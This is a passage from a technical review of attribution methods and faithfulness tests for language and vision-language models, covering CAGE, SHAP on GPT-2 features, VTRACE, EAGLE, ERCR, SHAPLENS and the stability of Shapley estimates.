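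### Passing credit through earlier sentences

All these tests treat a written response as a series of separate predictions. But when a model solves a problem in steps, the prompt may influence the answer mainly through the earlier steps. Ordinary scores can miss this indirect influence, as Nguyen's "noir" example showed.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this indirect credit. Their framework, CAGE, uses any attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every sentence before it, including generated ones. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated sentence's incoming scores add up to 1. These scores form a graph whose arrows always run from earlier sentences to later ones.

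Take a prompt with three sentences: Anna has three boxes (P1), each box holds four bananas (P2), and she eats two bananas (P3). The model first writes that 3 × 4 = 12 (G1) and then that 12 − 2 = 10 (G2). Suppose the graph has these weights:

| Generated sentence | P1 | P2 | P3 | G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| G2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An ordinary method that explains G2 in terms of the prompt discards the 0.6 and gives all the credit to P3. CAGE instead passes the 0.6 back through G1, half to P1 and half to P2. The answer's scores become 0.3 for P1, 0.3 for P2 and 0.4 for P3. For a whole response, with the weights in a matrix A, the calculation is

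Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A holds the direct effects, A² the effects through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends after a finite number of terms because no path can go backwards.

Because of the rescaling, the credit assigned to the sentences before G1 still adds up to one even if the model would have written G1 whatever the prompt. The graph also can't show that a sentence made the answer less likely, because negative scores are set to zero.

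#### The deletion results

Walker and Ewetz compared five attribution methods with and without CAGE on tasks that require several steps or several facts. In MorehopQA, the model combines facts from a passage to answer a question, and in Facts, it lists three of nine given claims. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens in order of attribution score and tracked the probability of the output. These are the deletion areas for Qwen3-8B, where lower is better.

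| Starting method | MorehopQA, ordinary | MorehopQA, CAGE | Facts, ordinary | Facts, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.207 | 0.159 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.209 | 0.160 |
| Context length probing | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.210 | 0.202 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.235 | 0.232 |

Context length probing, as Walker and Ewetz implement it, removes sentences like leave-one-out but measures the change in the whole next-token distribution.

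Including the results for Llama 3 8B and a second version of the test that also uses the sizes of the scores, there are 40 comparisons. CAGE did better in all of them, by 11% on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on arithmetic problems, by 16% on average, and in 40 more on smaller models. The comparisons aren't independent, since the two tests use the same examples and similar removals, and some improvements are as small as the one for context length probing on Facts. But it is hard to dismiss the improvements of about a quarter for leave-one-out and ReAGent in the table.

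The evidence for CAGE's particular design is weaker. On 100 MorehopQA examples with Qwen3-8B, removing the rescaling raised the deletion area for leave-one-out from 0.186 to 0.212, but slightly lowered it for attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients, from 0.351 to 0.346. CAGE still beat the ordinary method with or without rescaling, so passing credit through earlier sentences seems to matter more than exactly how the weights are normalised. Walker and Ewetz didn't compare CAGE with methods that fit a simple approximation to the model's behaviour, such as ContextCite or MExGen.

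### Interventions inside GPT-2

A faithfulness test is more convincing when researchers change the supposed cause directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, a study of sentiment classification with GPT-2 Small. They attributed predictions to internal features rather than words. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express a model's internal activations, turned the activations of one layer into 32,768 features, most of them zero for any given sentence. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and explained the probes with SHAP and two gradient methods.

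The researchers then raised the activation of one feature at a time in GPT-2 and recorded the change in the relative probability of "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. Across the 116 features compared, the attribution methods for a neural-network probe agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the interventions. SHAP's correlation with the size of the effects was 0.28, and its correlation with their direction was −0.16, which was not significantly different from zero. Attribution methods can evidently agree because they share assumptions, even when they misidentify the causes.

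However, part of the mismatch arises because SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions tested GPT-2. A feature can help a separate classifier recognise positive reviews without influencing GPT-2's next word. Even for a linear probe, where the SHAP values were exact, their correlation with effect size was only 0.26.

The way the researchers averaged the scores also makes the poor result on direction unsurprising. For a linear probe, the average SHAP value of feature j over many reviews is

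Φⱼ = wⱼ × (average of xⱼ in the test reviews − average of xⱼ in the background reviews)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the probe and xⱼ its activation. Both sets of reviews come from the same collection, so the two averages are nearly equal and the sign of their difference is largely chance. The weights on their own had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Scores for individual reviews also did better on direction than the averages, although their correlations remained low, at 0.09 to 0.14.

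#### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made 100 pairs of sentences by adding a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, and another 100 by deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence. They checked whether the scores identified the features whose activation had changed. For insertions, the AUROC was 0.792. For deletions, it was 0.520, hardly better than guessing, even though GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs.

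Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word makes small changes to many features. A simpler explanation may be that the scores describe the edited sentence, where the deleted word's features are usually inactive, and an inactive feature tends to score close to zero. An attribution method can only divide credit among what is present in the input, so if a summary leaves out a warning because the source document never mentioned it, no heat map over the document will show the omission.

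The study covers classification and internal features, on one task and in one layer of one small model. It doesn't show how well SHAP scores for the words in a prompt explain a written response.

### Planted and known sources in generated text

For written responses, researchers can add text to the prompt that is meant to influence the response, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with the hidden instruction that ContextCite usually found. Walker and Ewetz instead added text that should have no effect. They inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems, had the model write out its solution, and applied attribution methods to the solution's final sentence. A good method should attribute that sentence to the original sentences of the problem and not to the inserted ones.

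One test measured the proportion of original sentences that received a fair amount of credit, meaning between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal split. CAGE raised this proportion in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The largest gain was for ReAGent on Qwen3-4B, from 0.196 to 0.458. The highest proportion in the experiment was 0.635.

The measure barely penalizes credit given to distractors. In a problem where three original sentences alternate with two distractors, as in the paper's example, any original sentence with 17% to 50% of the total credit counts as correct. A method that gave each of the five sentences 20% would therefore get a perfect score. CAGE tends to spread credit over more sentences, which may explain part of its gain. The deletion tests are better evidence for CAGE.

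#### Biographies from a list of facts

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the source of each sentence is roughly known. The model receives a list of separate facts about a person and has to write a biography from them alone. A sentence that contains a birthplace and a date probably came from the facts that contain them, so simple string matching can find the likely sources without querying the model.

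To test a method, Rezaee and colleagues select every fact with a positive score for a given sentence of the biography. The model then writes one new biography from only the selected facts and another from only the rest. A separate model judges how well each preserves the original sentence by checking whether the new text implies it. The faithfulness gap is the first biography's result minus the second's. For comparison, the researchers also measure the gap by the log-likelihood of the original sentence, without generating any text. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B.

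| Method | Judged on new biographies | Measured by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| LIME, scored on new text | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| ESCI, the researchers' own method | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.180 |

ESCI is a small network trained on many prompts and responses to learn which sentences belong together. Once trained, it needs no further runs of the language model.

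String matching performs very differently in the two columns. Rezaee and colleagues prefer the first, arguing that likelihood tests are circular for methods that score the same likelihoods. That is a fair objection to leave-one-out or the usual LIME, but string matching doesn't use probabilities, so circularity can't explain its large lead in the second column.

The researchers acknowledge that the first column has a separate problem, because a model can fill in a missing fact from memory, especially when the person has a Wikipedia page. When they removed the facts that string matching had selected, the new biographies still scored an average of 0.54 for implying the original sentence, compared with 0.60 when the model had only those facts. The judge may add to the problem, because it had to choose between implication and contradiction even when a biography left the subject out. Testing on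 invented people would be better, since the model would have no facts about them to remember.

Gradient SHAP, one of the methods tested with access to the model's internals, had a gap of 0.160 on new biographies for Gemma-2-9B, below string matching (0.180) and LIME (0.250). This is one of the few direct results for a Shapley-style method on generated text, and it isn't encouraging, though it again concerns the gradient version.

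These gaps also depend on how many facts each method selects, much as the soft tests depended on the number of words. A method that gave every fact a positive score would supply the whole list for one biography and nothing for the other, which should produce a very large gap. Having every method select the same number of facts would remove this advantage.

#### Measuring each influence first

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) determines which information influenced a model's answer before asking the model to explain it. It compares the original answer with the model's answers to altered inputs, using a language model to judge whether they match. It then labels each piece of information by whether it influenced that model's answer. The labels have to account for chance because the models sample their answers at random. The study uses the labels to check models' statements about their own sources,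 but they could also be used to test attribution scores.

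## Removal tests on vision-language models that write answers

Explaining a vision-language model's answer may involve comparing how much a patch of the image and a word of the question influenced it. This requires ranking patches and words together, which is harder to get right than ranking them separately.

A photograph can fill several hundred positions in the input and a question only twenty. If a banana covers fifteen patches, the credit for its colour is split among them, while the credit for the word "colour" stays in one place, so the word may rank above every patch. Patch and word scores can also have different scales, because the image vectors come from a separate encoder. When the model reasons before it answers, much of the image evidence reaches the answer through words the model has already written.

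In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly counts two dogs in a picture, but two earlier attribution methods put no image patch among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question make up much of the top ten.

### Attention and relevance methods

Most methods in these tests trace information through the network without removing anything. Attention rollout averages the attention weights in each layer, mixes them equally with an identity matrix to represent the information that stays in place, and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. It ignores the content each position passes on, so a patch can score highly even if its vector barely affects the answer. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. It needs one backward pass per explained token, so long responses take a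 lot of computation.

Other methods measure the vectors that pass between positions. Information flow routes (IFR) estimates how much each token contributes to the updates in every layer. FlashTrace traces attribution from the answer back to the important reasoning tokens, and from there to the input, in a limited number of steps.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, use a cheaper calculation. Attention adds a vector from each earlier position to the position that is about to produce a word. Multiplying that vector by the word's column in the output matrix shows how much it directly raises the word's logit:

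c(patch) = Σ attention weight × (vector from the patch · output vector of the word)

The sum runs over all layers and attention heads. It needs no extra model runs, because the model has already computed the vectors. It leaves out indirect contributions to the word. Gong and colleagues justify this by citing earlier findings that such contributions are minor. For models that reason before answering, they add a version that follows attention from the image to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer.

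### VTRACE

Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, adds up the contributions along every route from an image patch or word to the response, including indirect routes. It then rescales the image scores to make them comparable with the text scores.

It starts by scoring how much each token i contributes to each later token j:

Wᵢⱼ = average over layers of max(0, Σₕ αⱼᵢ ⟨f̃ᵢ, Δⱼ⟩) / ‖Δⱼ‖

Here Δⱼ is the total update that attention makes to token j in a layer, and αⱼᵢ is head h's attention weight from j to i. For an input token, f̃ᵢ is the vector that token i supplies, minus the average vector of its own modality. The score is large when this vector points in the same direction as the update. Subtracting the average removes what all patches have in common, leaving what distinguishes each patch.

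The software then divides W by its largest entry to get Ŵ and sums over paths of every length:

R = Ŵ + Ŵ² + Ŵ³ + … = (I − Ŵ)⁻¹ − I

This is the same sum that Walker and Ewetz use in CAGE, applied to tokens instead of sentences. Suppose a model answers the question "Is the banana ripe?" with "It is green and unripe, so no." A patch showing the banana might contribute to the word "no" along these paths:

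| Path from the patch to "no" | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 |
| Through "green" | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Through "unripe" | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Through "green" and then "unripe" | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| All paths | 0.45 |

A background patch with a direct contribution of 0.10 and no indirect ones would rank above the banana if the method counted only direct contributions, but it ranks far below the banana when the method counts all paths.

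To get one score per token, VTRACE multiplies what flows out of a token toward the explained response by one plus what flows into it:

u = (1 + inflow) × outflow

A path from a patch through the word "ripe" in the question adds to the scores of both the patch and the word, so the scores don't divide up a total effect. They also tend to favour the question, because it comes after the image in the prompt and passes on information from it.

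#### Splitting the credit between image and text

The last step corrects the balance. The software measures how far the log-probability of the fixed response drops without the image, without the question's text, and without both. It then treats image and text as two players and computes their exact Shapley values:

φ_image = ½ (D_image + D_both − D_text)

φ_text = ½ (D_text + D_both − D_image)

Suppose the drops are 2 without the image, 6 without the text and 7 without both. The image gets ½ (2 + 7 − 6) = 1.5 and the text gets ½ (6 + 7 − 2) = 5.5. These add up to 7, and the image's share is 1.5 / 7, or 21%.

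VTRACE multiplies all the image scores by the number that gives them that share. If the image scores originally add up to 10 and the text scores to 110, the multiplier is 3, which raises the image total to 30, or 21% of the new combined total of 140. The patches keep their order relative to each other, and so do the words. If either Shapley value is zero or negative, the software skips this step.

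#### The officer's cap

In one example, the model's response depends on an officer's cap. Ranking patches by direct contribution puts the key patch only 164th of 176. Following the single strongest path raises it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raises it to second. The patch affected the response through words in the reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge", each of which carried only a little of the evidence.

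This is a hand-picked case, but Yuan and colleagues also report averages. With direct contributions alone, 58% of a generated token's credit goes to the 20 tokens immediately before it, while with all paths, 75% goes to tokens further back. The image's share of the credit for the answer rises from 0.7% with direct contributions to 6.2% with paths of up to eight steps and 8.5% with all paths.

Their ablation, which removes one component at a time, shows that indirect paths also matter in removal tests. Without them, the insertion area falls from 0.631 to 0.578 for image patches and from 0.610 to 0.470 for patches and words together. Gong and colleagues' assumption that indirect contributions are minor may still be reasonable for captions, where the model writes little reasoning for the evidence to pass through.

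#### Results

The main experiment compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote one response to each question, including its reasoning, and every method explained the same text. The software blurred image patches and replaced question tokens with padding, in up to 20 groups ordered by score. After each group, it measured the average probability of the response's tokens, scaled so that the fully altered input is 0 and the original is 1. The table gives VTRACE's areas, with the best result of any other method in brackets.

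| Benchmark | Insertion, image only | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image only | Deletion, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.600 (0.563) | 0.581 (0.554) | 0.352 (0.384) | 0.180 (0.204) |
| MathVista | 0.662 (0.600) | 0.647 (0.574) | 0.311 (0.354) | 0.178 (0.241) |
| MMMU | 0.665 (0.627) | 0.660 (0.629) | 0.379 (0.417) | 0.159 (0.178) |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.645 (0.604) | 0.619 (0.584) | 0.378 (0.413) | 0.181 (0.212) |
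| MathVerse | 0.684 (0.644) | 0.606 (0.568) | 0.296 (0.341) | 0.187 (0.241) |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.557 (0.531) | 0.571 (0.530) | 0.309 (0.324) | 0.207 (0.255) |

VTRACE did best in every column. For image and text together, its mean insertion area was 7.1% higher than the best competitors', and its mean deletion area was 18.0% lower. For the image alone, the differences were 6.8% and 9.3%. ReAGent, the only competitor that works mainly by replacing tokens, came last in most comparisons.

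On other models, VTRACE usually scored best. But for InternVL3.5-8B on VisualPuzzles, attention rollout had a higher image-only insertion area than VTRACE, at 0.622 against 0.617. On MMStar, FlashTrace had a slightly better deletion area than VTRACE for image and text together, at 0.101 against 0.103.

#### Does the calibration make the test circular?

The last step of VTRACE measures nearly the same thing as the removal test. Both keep the response fixed, remove parts of the input (replacing words with padding), and record how far the response's probability falls. VTRACE's three extra model runs therefore measure, before the test, how strongly the response depends on the image and on the text, which helps to rank image regions and words together. Methods that only trace internal signals don't measure this.

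This advantage seems to be modest. Without the calibration, VTRACE's joint insertion area falls from 0.610 to 0.602 and its deletion area rises from 0.187 to 0.200. Its average leads over the best competitors are about 0.04 on both measures, so the calibration may account for a fifth of the first and a third of the second. (The comparison is rough, since the ablation's averages differ slightly from those of the main experiment.)

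A second metric, MAS, deserves more suspicion because it also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in probability, and the calibration sets the sizes from those changes. VTRACE's joint lead is much larger on MAS, at 18.4% for insertion and 29.6% for deletion.

The calibration multiplies every patch score by the same positive number, which leaves the order of the patches unchanged, so it can't explain the image-only results. VTRACE's lead on MMStar (0.600 against 0.563), which is the best evidence for the method, must come from the path sums and the subtraction of averages.

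Because the test scores a fixed response, the words after "the officer is wearing a cap" can remain probable even when the cap is removed from the photograph. The test therefore can't show whether the model would have reasoned differently without the cap. Blurring the cap and letting the model write a new response would show this.

### EAGLE

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, search directly for the image regions that matter. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into 64 irregular regions of similar pixels. It then looks for a small set S that is both sufficient and necessary for the response. For one token, the objective is

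F(S) = p(token | S) + 1 − p(token | everything except S)

and for several tokens the software adds up their objectives. If the banana region alone gives "green" a probability of 0.7, and the rest of the image without it gives 0.2, then F = 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5. A region showing the table might have values of 0.3 and 0.85, so F = 0.45.

A greedy search picks the region with the highest F, then the region that raises F most when added to the first, and so on. Ordering 64 regions this way takes 2,080 evaluations of F. Each evaluation requires running the model on two altered images, for a total of about 4,160 runs.

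EAGLE's first choice is closely related to Shapley values. For a single region, F gives equal weight to the region's value on its own and the drop in value when only that region is removed. This ranks regions in the same order as KernelSHAP does when KernelSHAP samples only the coalitions with one region and those with all but one. From the second choice onward, the two methods differ because the value EAGLE gives each new region depends on the regions already chosen.

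#### Captions and answers

Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on captions for COCO photographs and on questions from MMVP, a benchmark of visual details that models often miss. For each measure, the table compares EAGLE with the better of two gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++.

| Task and model | Insertion, best competitor | Insertion, EAGLE | Deletion, best competitor | Deletion, EAGLE |
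|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.530 | 0.597 | 0.517 | 0.455 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.561 | 0.701 | 0.507 | 0.460 |
| Captions, InternVL3.5-4B | 0.627 | 0.767 | 0.573 | 0.465 |
| Questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.751 | 0.782 | 0.721 | 0.700 |
| Questions, InternVL3.5-4B | 0.735 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.678 |

For captions, EAGLE improved insertion by an average of 20.0% and deletion by 13.4%. For questions, the paper's introduction gives improvements of 20.6% and 8.1%, but those figures cover only tokens whose scores change by more than 0.2 when the model can't see the image. Across whole answers, the improvements in the table average about 5% and 4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the many words in an answer that follow from reasoning and the language prior.

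EAGLE needs no gradients, which saves memory. It used 17.68 GB to explain a caption by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while IGOS++ used 96.90 GB. But EAGLE was slower, taking 436 seconds compared with 63 for IGOS++.

#### Searching for a good test result

Comparing EAGLE's objective with the test makes these results less surprising. EAGLE searches for an ordering of regions that maximises the sum of F over the first region, the first two, the first three and so on. At each step, the first part of F is the height of the insertion curve, and the second part is one minus the height of the deletion curve. Apart from a constant and the scale, the sum is therefore the insertion area minus the deletion area.

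EAGLE therefore searches for the order of regions that scores best in the two tests. That is legitimate if the goal is to optimise these scores, and Chen and colleagues suggest that their results indicate a potential upper bound for attribution methods. But a high score isn't independent evidence of faithfulness. A search through thousands of damaged images can also find orders that score well because the model reacts oddly to the damage.

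The ablation offers a partly independent check, because it includes searches that use only half of the objective. These are the results for captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Objective | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |
| Best competitor | 0.561 | 0.507 |

EAGLE's sufficiency search accounts for nearly all of its performance on the insertion test, and its necessity search accounts for nearly all of its performance on the deletion test. When each search is scored on the test it didn't optimise, the necessity search still beats the best competitor at insertion, but the sufficiency search does worse than the best competitor at deletion.

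In a check that was not part of the objective, Chen and colleagues took words for objects in the captions and tested whether the highest-scoring point fell inside the object's bounding box. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the point fell inside the box for 78% of words with EAGLE, 67% with IGOS++ and 54% with TAM, a method based on internal activations. As with PixelSHAP, this shows agreement with what people would expect, but the model may have used something else.

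#### Removing the cause of an error

EAGLE can also look for the image regions behind a wrong answer. If a model wrongly says that a photograph contains a snowboard, EAGLE looks for regions that make the correct answer, "No", less likely and removes them. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 had mistaken a surfboard for a snowboard. In another, InternVL3.5 recognised a spoon only after EAGLE removed the head of a fork that partly covered it.

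Chen and colleagues checked the models' new answers instead of probabilities. On the three main models, removing at most 10% of the regions corrected about twice as many errors with EAGLE as with the best competitor. This test directly shows that the regions affect the answer, but it requires knowing the right answer first. When the only choices are "Yes" and "No", any removal that changes a wrong answer counts as a correction.

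#### Image or language prior?

EAGLE also scores how much each word depends on the image, by tracking the word's probability as regions return in order of importance:

I = Σᵣ [ p(word | first r regions) − lowest such p ]

A word whose probability barely changes gets a low score, which Chen and colleagues interpret as reliance on the language prior. However, the formula takes the lowest probability from sets with at least one region, so "banana" scores zero if the first region alone makes it as likely as the whole image does. The score would then suggest that the word does not depend on the image, even though a single region fully accounts for it. Starting the sum from an image with no regions would avoid this.

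### Testing only small removals

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains one word at a time with the logit lens, which multiplies the model's internal vector at each image position by the output matrix, as if the model were about to write a word there. For a word such as "banana", the logits at each position form a heat map of where the model represents something like a banana, which may not be where it got the word from.

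Their method, ERCR, refines these maps in two ways. It averages maps from three sizes of the same image, since an object that straddles two patches at one size may fit into one at another. It then builds a map C from the preceding words and subtracts as much of it as fits the target word's map A:

A − βC, with β = ⟨A, C⟩ / ⟨C, C⟩

The subtraction is meant to remove patterns left over from earlier words, but it can also remove real evidence. In "green banana", both words depend on the same region, so subtracting the map for "green" weakens the region's score for "banana". For words that name objects, the subtraction removed 83% of the map outside the object's outline, but also 58% of the map inside it.

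Liang and colleagues tested the maps by removing or restoring the 10%, 20% and 30% of the image that each map ranked highest. With Qwen2-VL-2B, removing 10% lowered the log-probability of the word by 1.205 for ERCR and 0.942 for TAM, which divides the probability by about 3.3 and 2.6. ERCR was also ahead at the other levels and on three other models. Its lead in the restoring test shrank from 0.209 at 10% to 0.033 at 30%.

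The numerical comparison covers only removals of up to 30%, because a small change to an image has a roughly linear effect on the output. With large removals, the effect may depend more on how unnatural the image has become, or on a probability that can't fall much further. The charts show the full curves.

The reasoning is sound for deletion, although blanking out a tenth of an image can still be a drastic change. It doesn't work for insertion because restoring 10% of an image leaves 90% missing, so the smallest insertions produce the least natural images in the test.

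Gong and colleagues restored parts of photographs from OpenPSG, a dataset of scenes with labelled objects, onto a blank canvas. They scored how likely the response was, with 0 meaning as likely as with the blank canvas and 100 meaning as likely as with the full image.

| Method | 5% restored | 15% restored | 30% restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | −11.77 | 3.93 | 39.66 |
| TAM | −3.69 | 8.40 | 30.92 |
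| Gong and colleagues' method | −2.71 | 9.18 | 35.87 |
| Attention rollout | −8.38 | −2.75 | 24.36 |

AttnLRP did worst of the seven methods at 5% and best at 30%. The negative scores mean that a few isolated fragments made the response less likely than no image at all. Comparing the methods at only one small level could therefore reverse their order.

### Blurring, blanking and blocking attention

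The removal rule affects what a test measures. Blurring keeps an image looking fairly natural. It removes fine detail, such as the numbers in a geometry diagram, but leaves colours and large shapes. A blurred green banana is still green, so a deletion test could wrongly suggest that the banana has little to do with the answer "green".

Blanking a region removes its colour but can leave its silhouette. The negative scores on OpenPSG suggest that image fragments on a blank canvas can mislead a model.

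Blocking attention avoids artificial pixels, and in Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' comparison it came closest to a prompt without an image. But it may not remove a patch completely because, as Liang and colleagues stress, image vectors already contain information from neighbouring regions. If the image encoder has passed some of the banana's colour to the patches around it, the decoder can still get the colour from those patches. Blocking attention also requires access to the model's internals, which blurring the image does not.

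Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the removal rule, but the tests of VTRACE, EAGLE and ERCR include no such check. VTRACE uses one rule to calibrate its scores (padding the image's vectors) and another to test them (blurring pixels). If padding does more damage than blurring, the calibrated image share will be too high for the test. Repeating the main comparisons with a second rule would show which results depend on the first.

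### SHAPLENS

Shapley values appear more prominently in SHAPLENS, a method for detecting objects that a model names but that aren't in the picture. Samyoun, Xiao and Du (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Multi-Object Hallucination and Bias Detection in Vision-Language Models*, start from an object label and the box where the object should be. The players are the patches inside the box. The value of a coalition is the highest cosine similarity between any of its patches' internal vectors and an embedding of the label:

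v(S) = highest similarity between the label and a patch in S

The software estimates each patch's score from 50 random orders and averages the scores over patches and several middle layers. The software flags the object as hallucinated if the average falls below a threshold that adapts to the distribution of the scores.

This value function doesn't measure the model's output. A high score means that some patch resembles the label, which may help detect hallucinations but doesn't show that the patch led the model to write the word. The method also removes patches only after the model has mixed information between them, a limitation that Samyoun and colleagues acknowledge.

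It is also unclear what the Shapley calculation adds. By completeness, exact Shapley values would add up to the highest similarity in the box, so their average would be that similarity divided by the number of patches, which can be computed without sampling. SHAPLENS multiplies each marginal contribution by an extra weight, so its scores aren't exactly Shapley values, but their average still reflects little more than the highest similarities.

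The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on images from ADE, a dataset of complex scenes. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Flags that were wrong | Implied share of hallucinated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPLENS | 84.0% | 0.913 | 2.7% | 97% |
| OPERA (attention) | 73.2% | 0.113 | 91.6% | 10% |
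| CLIP similarity | 66.0% | 0.644 | 46.8% | 38% |
| Contextual embeddings | 45.8% | 0.581 | 39.9% | 67% |

On COCO, SHAPLENS had an accuracy of 81.3%, and OPERA came second with 71.2%.

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other three. It ranges from 10% to 97%, but it should be the same in every row if the methods judged the same labels. Either they judged different labels or the metrics don't mean the same thing in every row. If 97% of the labels were hallucinated, flagging every label would be 97% accurate, which is more accurate than SHAPLENS.

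The competing method most similar in design to SHAPLENS is contextual embeddings, which also uses the highest similarity between a patch and the label. It mainly differs by using one layer and a fixed threshold, so the adaptive threshold may account for much of SHAPLENS's advantage over it.

Samyoun and colleagues also report that the results changed by at most 0.0003 when they hid up to 30% of the image, added noise, or showed the model only a quarter of the image. They present this as robustness, but a score for visual evidence should fall when the evidence disappears, so near-constant results could also mean that SHAPLENS responds very little to the image.

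### Missing Shapley baselines

None of the seven methods that Yuan and colleagues compared with VTRACE estimates Shapley values for patches or words. Neither do any of the three methods compared with EAGLE or the thirteen compared with ERCR. Samyoun and colleagues did include two other Shapley variants, but compared how well they detect hallucinations, not how well they explain responses.

Computing time may be one reason. VTRACE explains a whole response in a median of 0.26 seconds, while KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions took Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues about 23 seconds for a one-word answer. That is slow for routine use but feasible for a benchmark of a few hundred examples. EAGLE's search already takes about 4,160 model runs, enough for KernelSHAP to sample that many coalitions of the same 64 regions, so computing time is no obstacle there.

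EAGLE would probably still come out ahead of Shapley values on insertion and deletion, because it searches for the order that does best on them. The comparison would show how much the search gains over scores not optimised for the test. The outcome for VTRACE is harder to predict, because KernelSHAP measures the effects of removal directly, as the test does, but its estimates would be noisy with hundreds of patches as players. Until someone runs these comparisons, the results support claims that VTRACE and EAGLE outperform particular attention, gradient and relevance methods, but not that they outperform Shapley values.

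## Whether the scores stay the same when the computation is repeated

Repeating an explanation can produce a different heat map. The software may have sampled different coalitions, the model may have written a different response, the input may contain a new typo, or the developer may have retrained the model. Sampling coalitions or responses adds noise, which extra model runs reduce. But a changed input or a retrained model can have different correct scores, and in that case extra runs won't make the heat maps agree.

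### Close scores change places easily

Suppose the true scores of three words are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10, and each run estimates every score with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.02. The error in the difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02 = 0.028. This is larger than the 0.02 gap between the top two words, so a single run puts them in the wrong order 24% of the time, and two runs give different orders 36% of the time. The third word's true score is 0.18 below the second's, so a run almost never ranks it above the second.

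All three estimates are equally accurate, so a measure of accuracy such as the squared error can't show which part of the ranking is reliable. Getting the top two words in the right order takes a lot of computation. Halving the error takes four times as many model runs, and two explanations would still disagree about the order 15% of the time. With sixteen times as many runs, they would disagree about 0.5% of the time. When the difference between two scores is this small, it usually makes more sense to report a tie.

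### Sampling coalitions

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of coalitions affects the scores for text. They explained the labels that two BERT classifiers gave to 500 Yelp reviews and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They explained each text five times, changing only the random seed. The table shows how well pairs of explanations of the same text agreed.

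| Estimator | Rank correlation, Yelp | Shared words in top five, Yelp | Squared difference, Yelp | Rank correlation, MNLI | Shared words in top five, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 coalitions | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 coalitions | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 4.1 |
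| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 3.5 |

The method in the last row adds the words one at a time in 25 random orders, which takes about 2,500 model runs for a text of 100 tokens.

With 200 coalitions, a typical budget, two explanations of the same review shared only about one of their five top words. The squared difference is a poor guide to this problem. It was smallest for KernelSHAP with 25 coalitions, whose rankings were almost unrelated. Probably 25 coalitions are too few to determine the scores of a long review, so the regression returns scores close to zero. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of only −0.41 between squared difference and rank stability on Yelp. (They call it not significant but give a p-value below 0.05, which normally means the opposite.)

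Stability was much lower at 20 tokens than for shorter texts, and it generally kept falling as texts grew longer. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because short phrases can strongly affect the label. The effect of "not good", for example, shows up only when comparing coalitions with and without the right words, and a longer text contains many more phrases for the same number of coalitions to cover.

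The noise also makes explanations less faithful. When the researchers masked the highest-scoring words, the classifiers' accuracy fell less with rankings from 200 coalitions than with rankings from 2,000 or 8,000.

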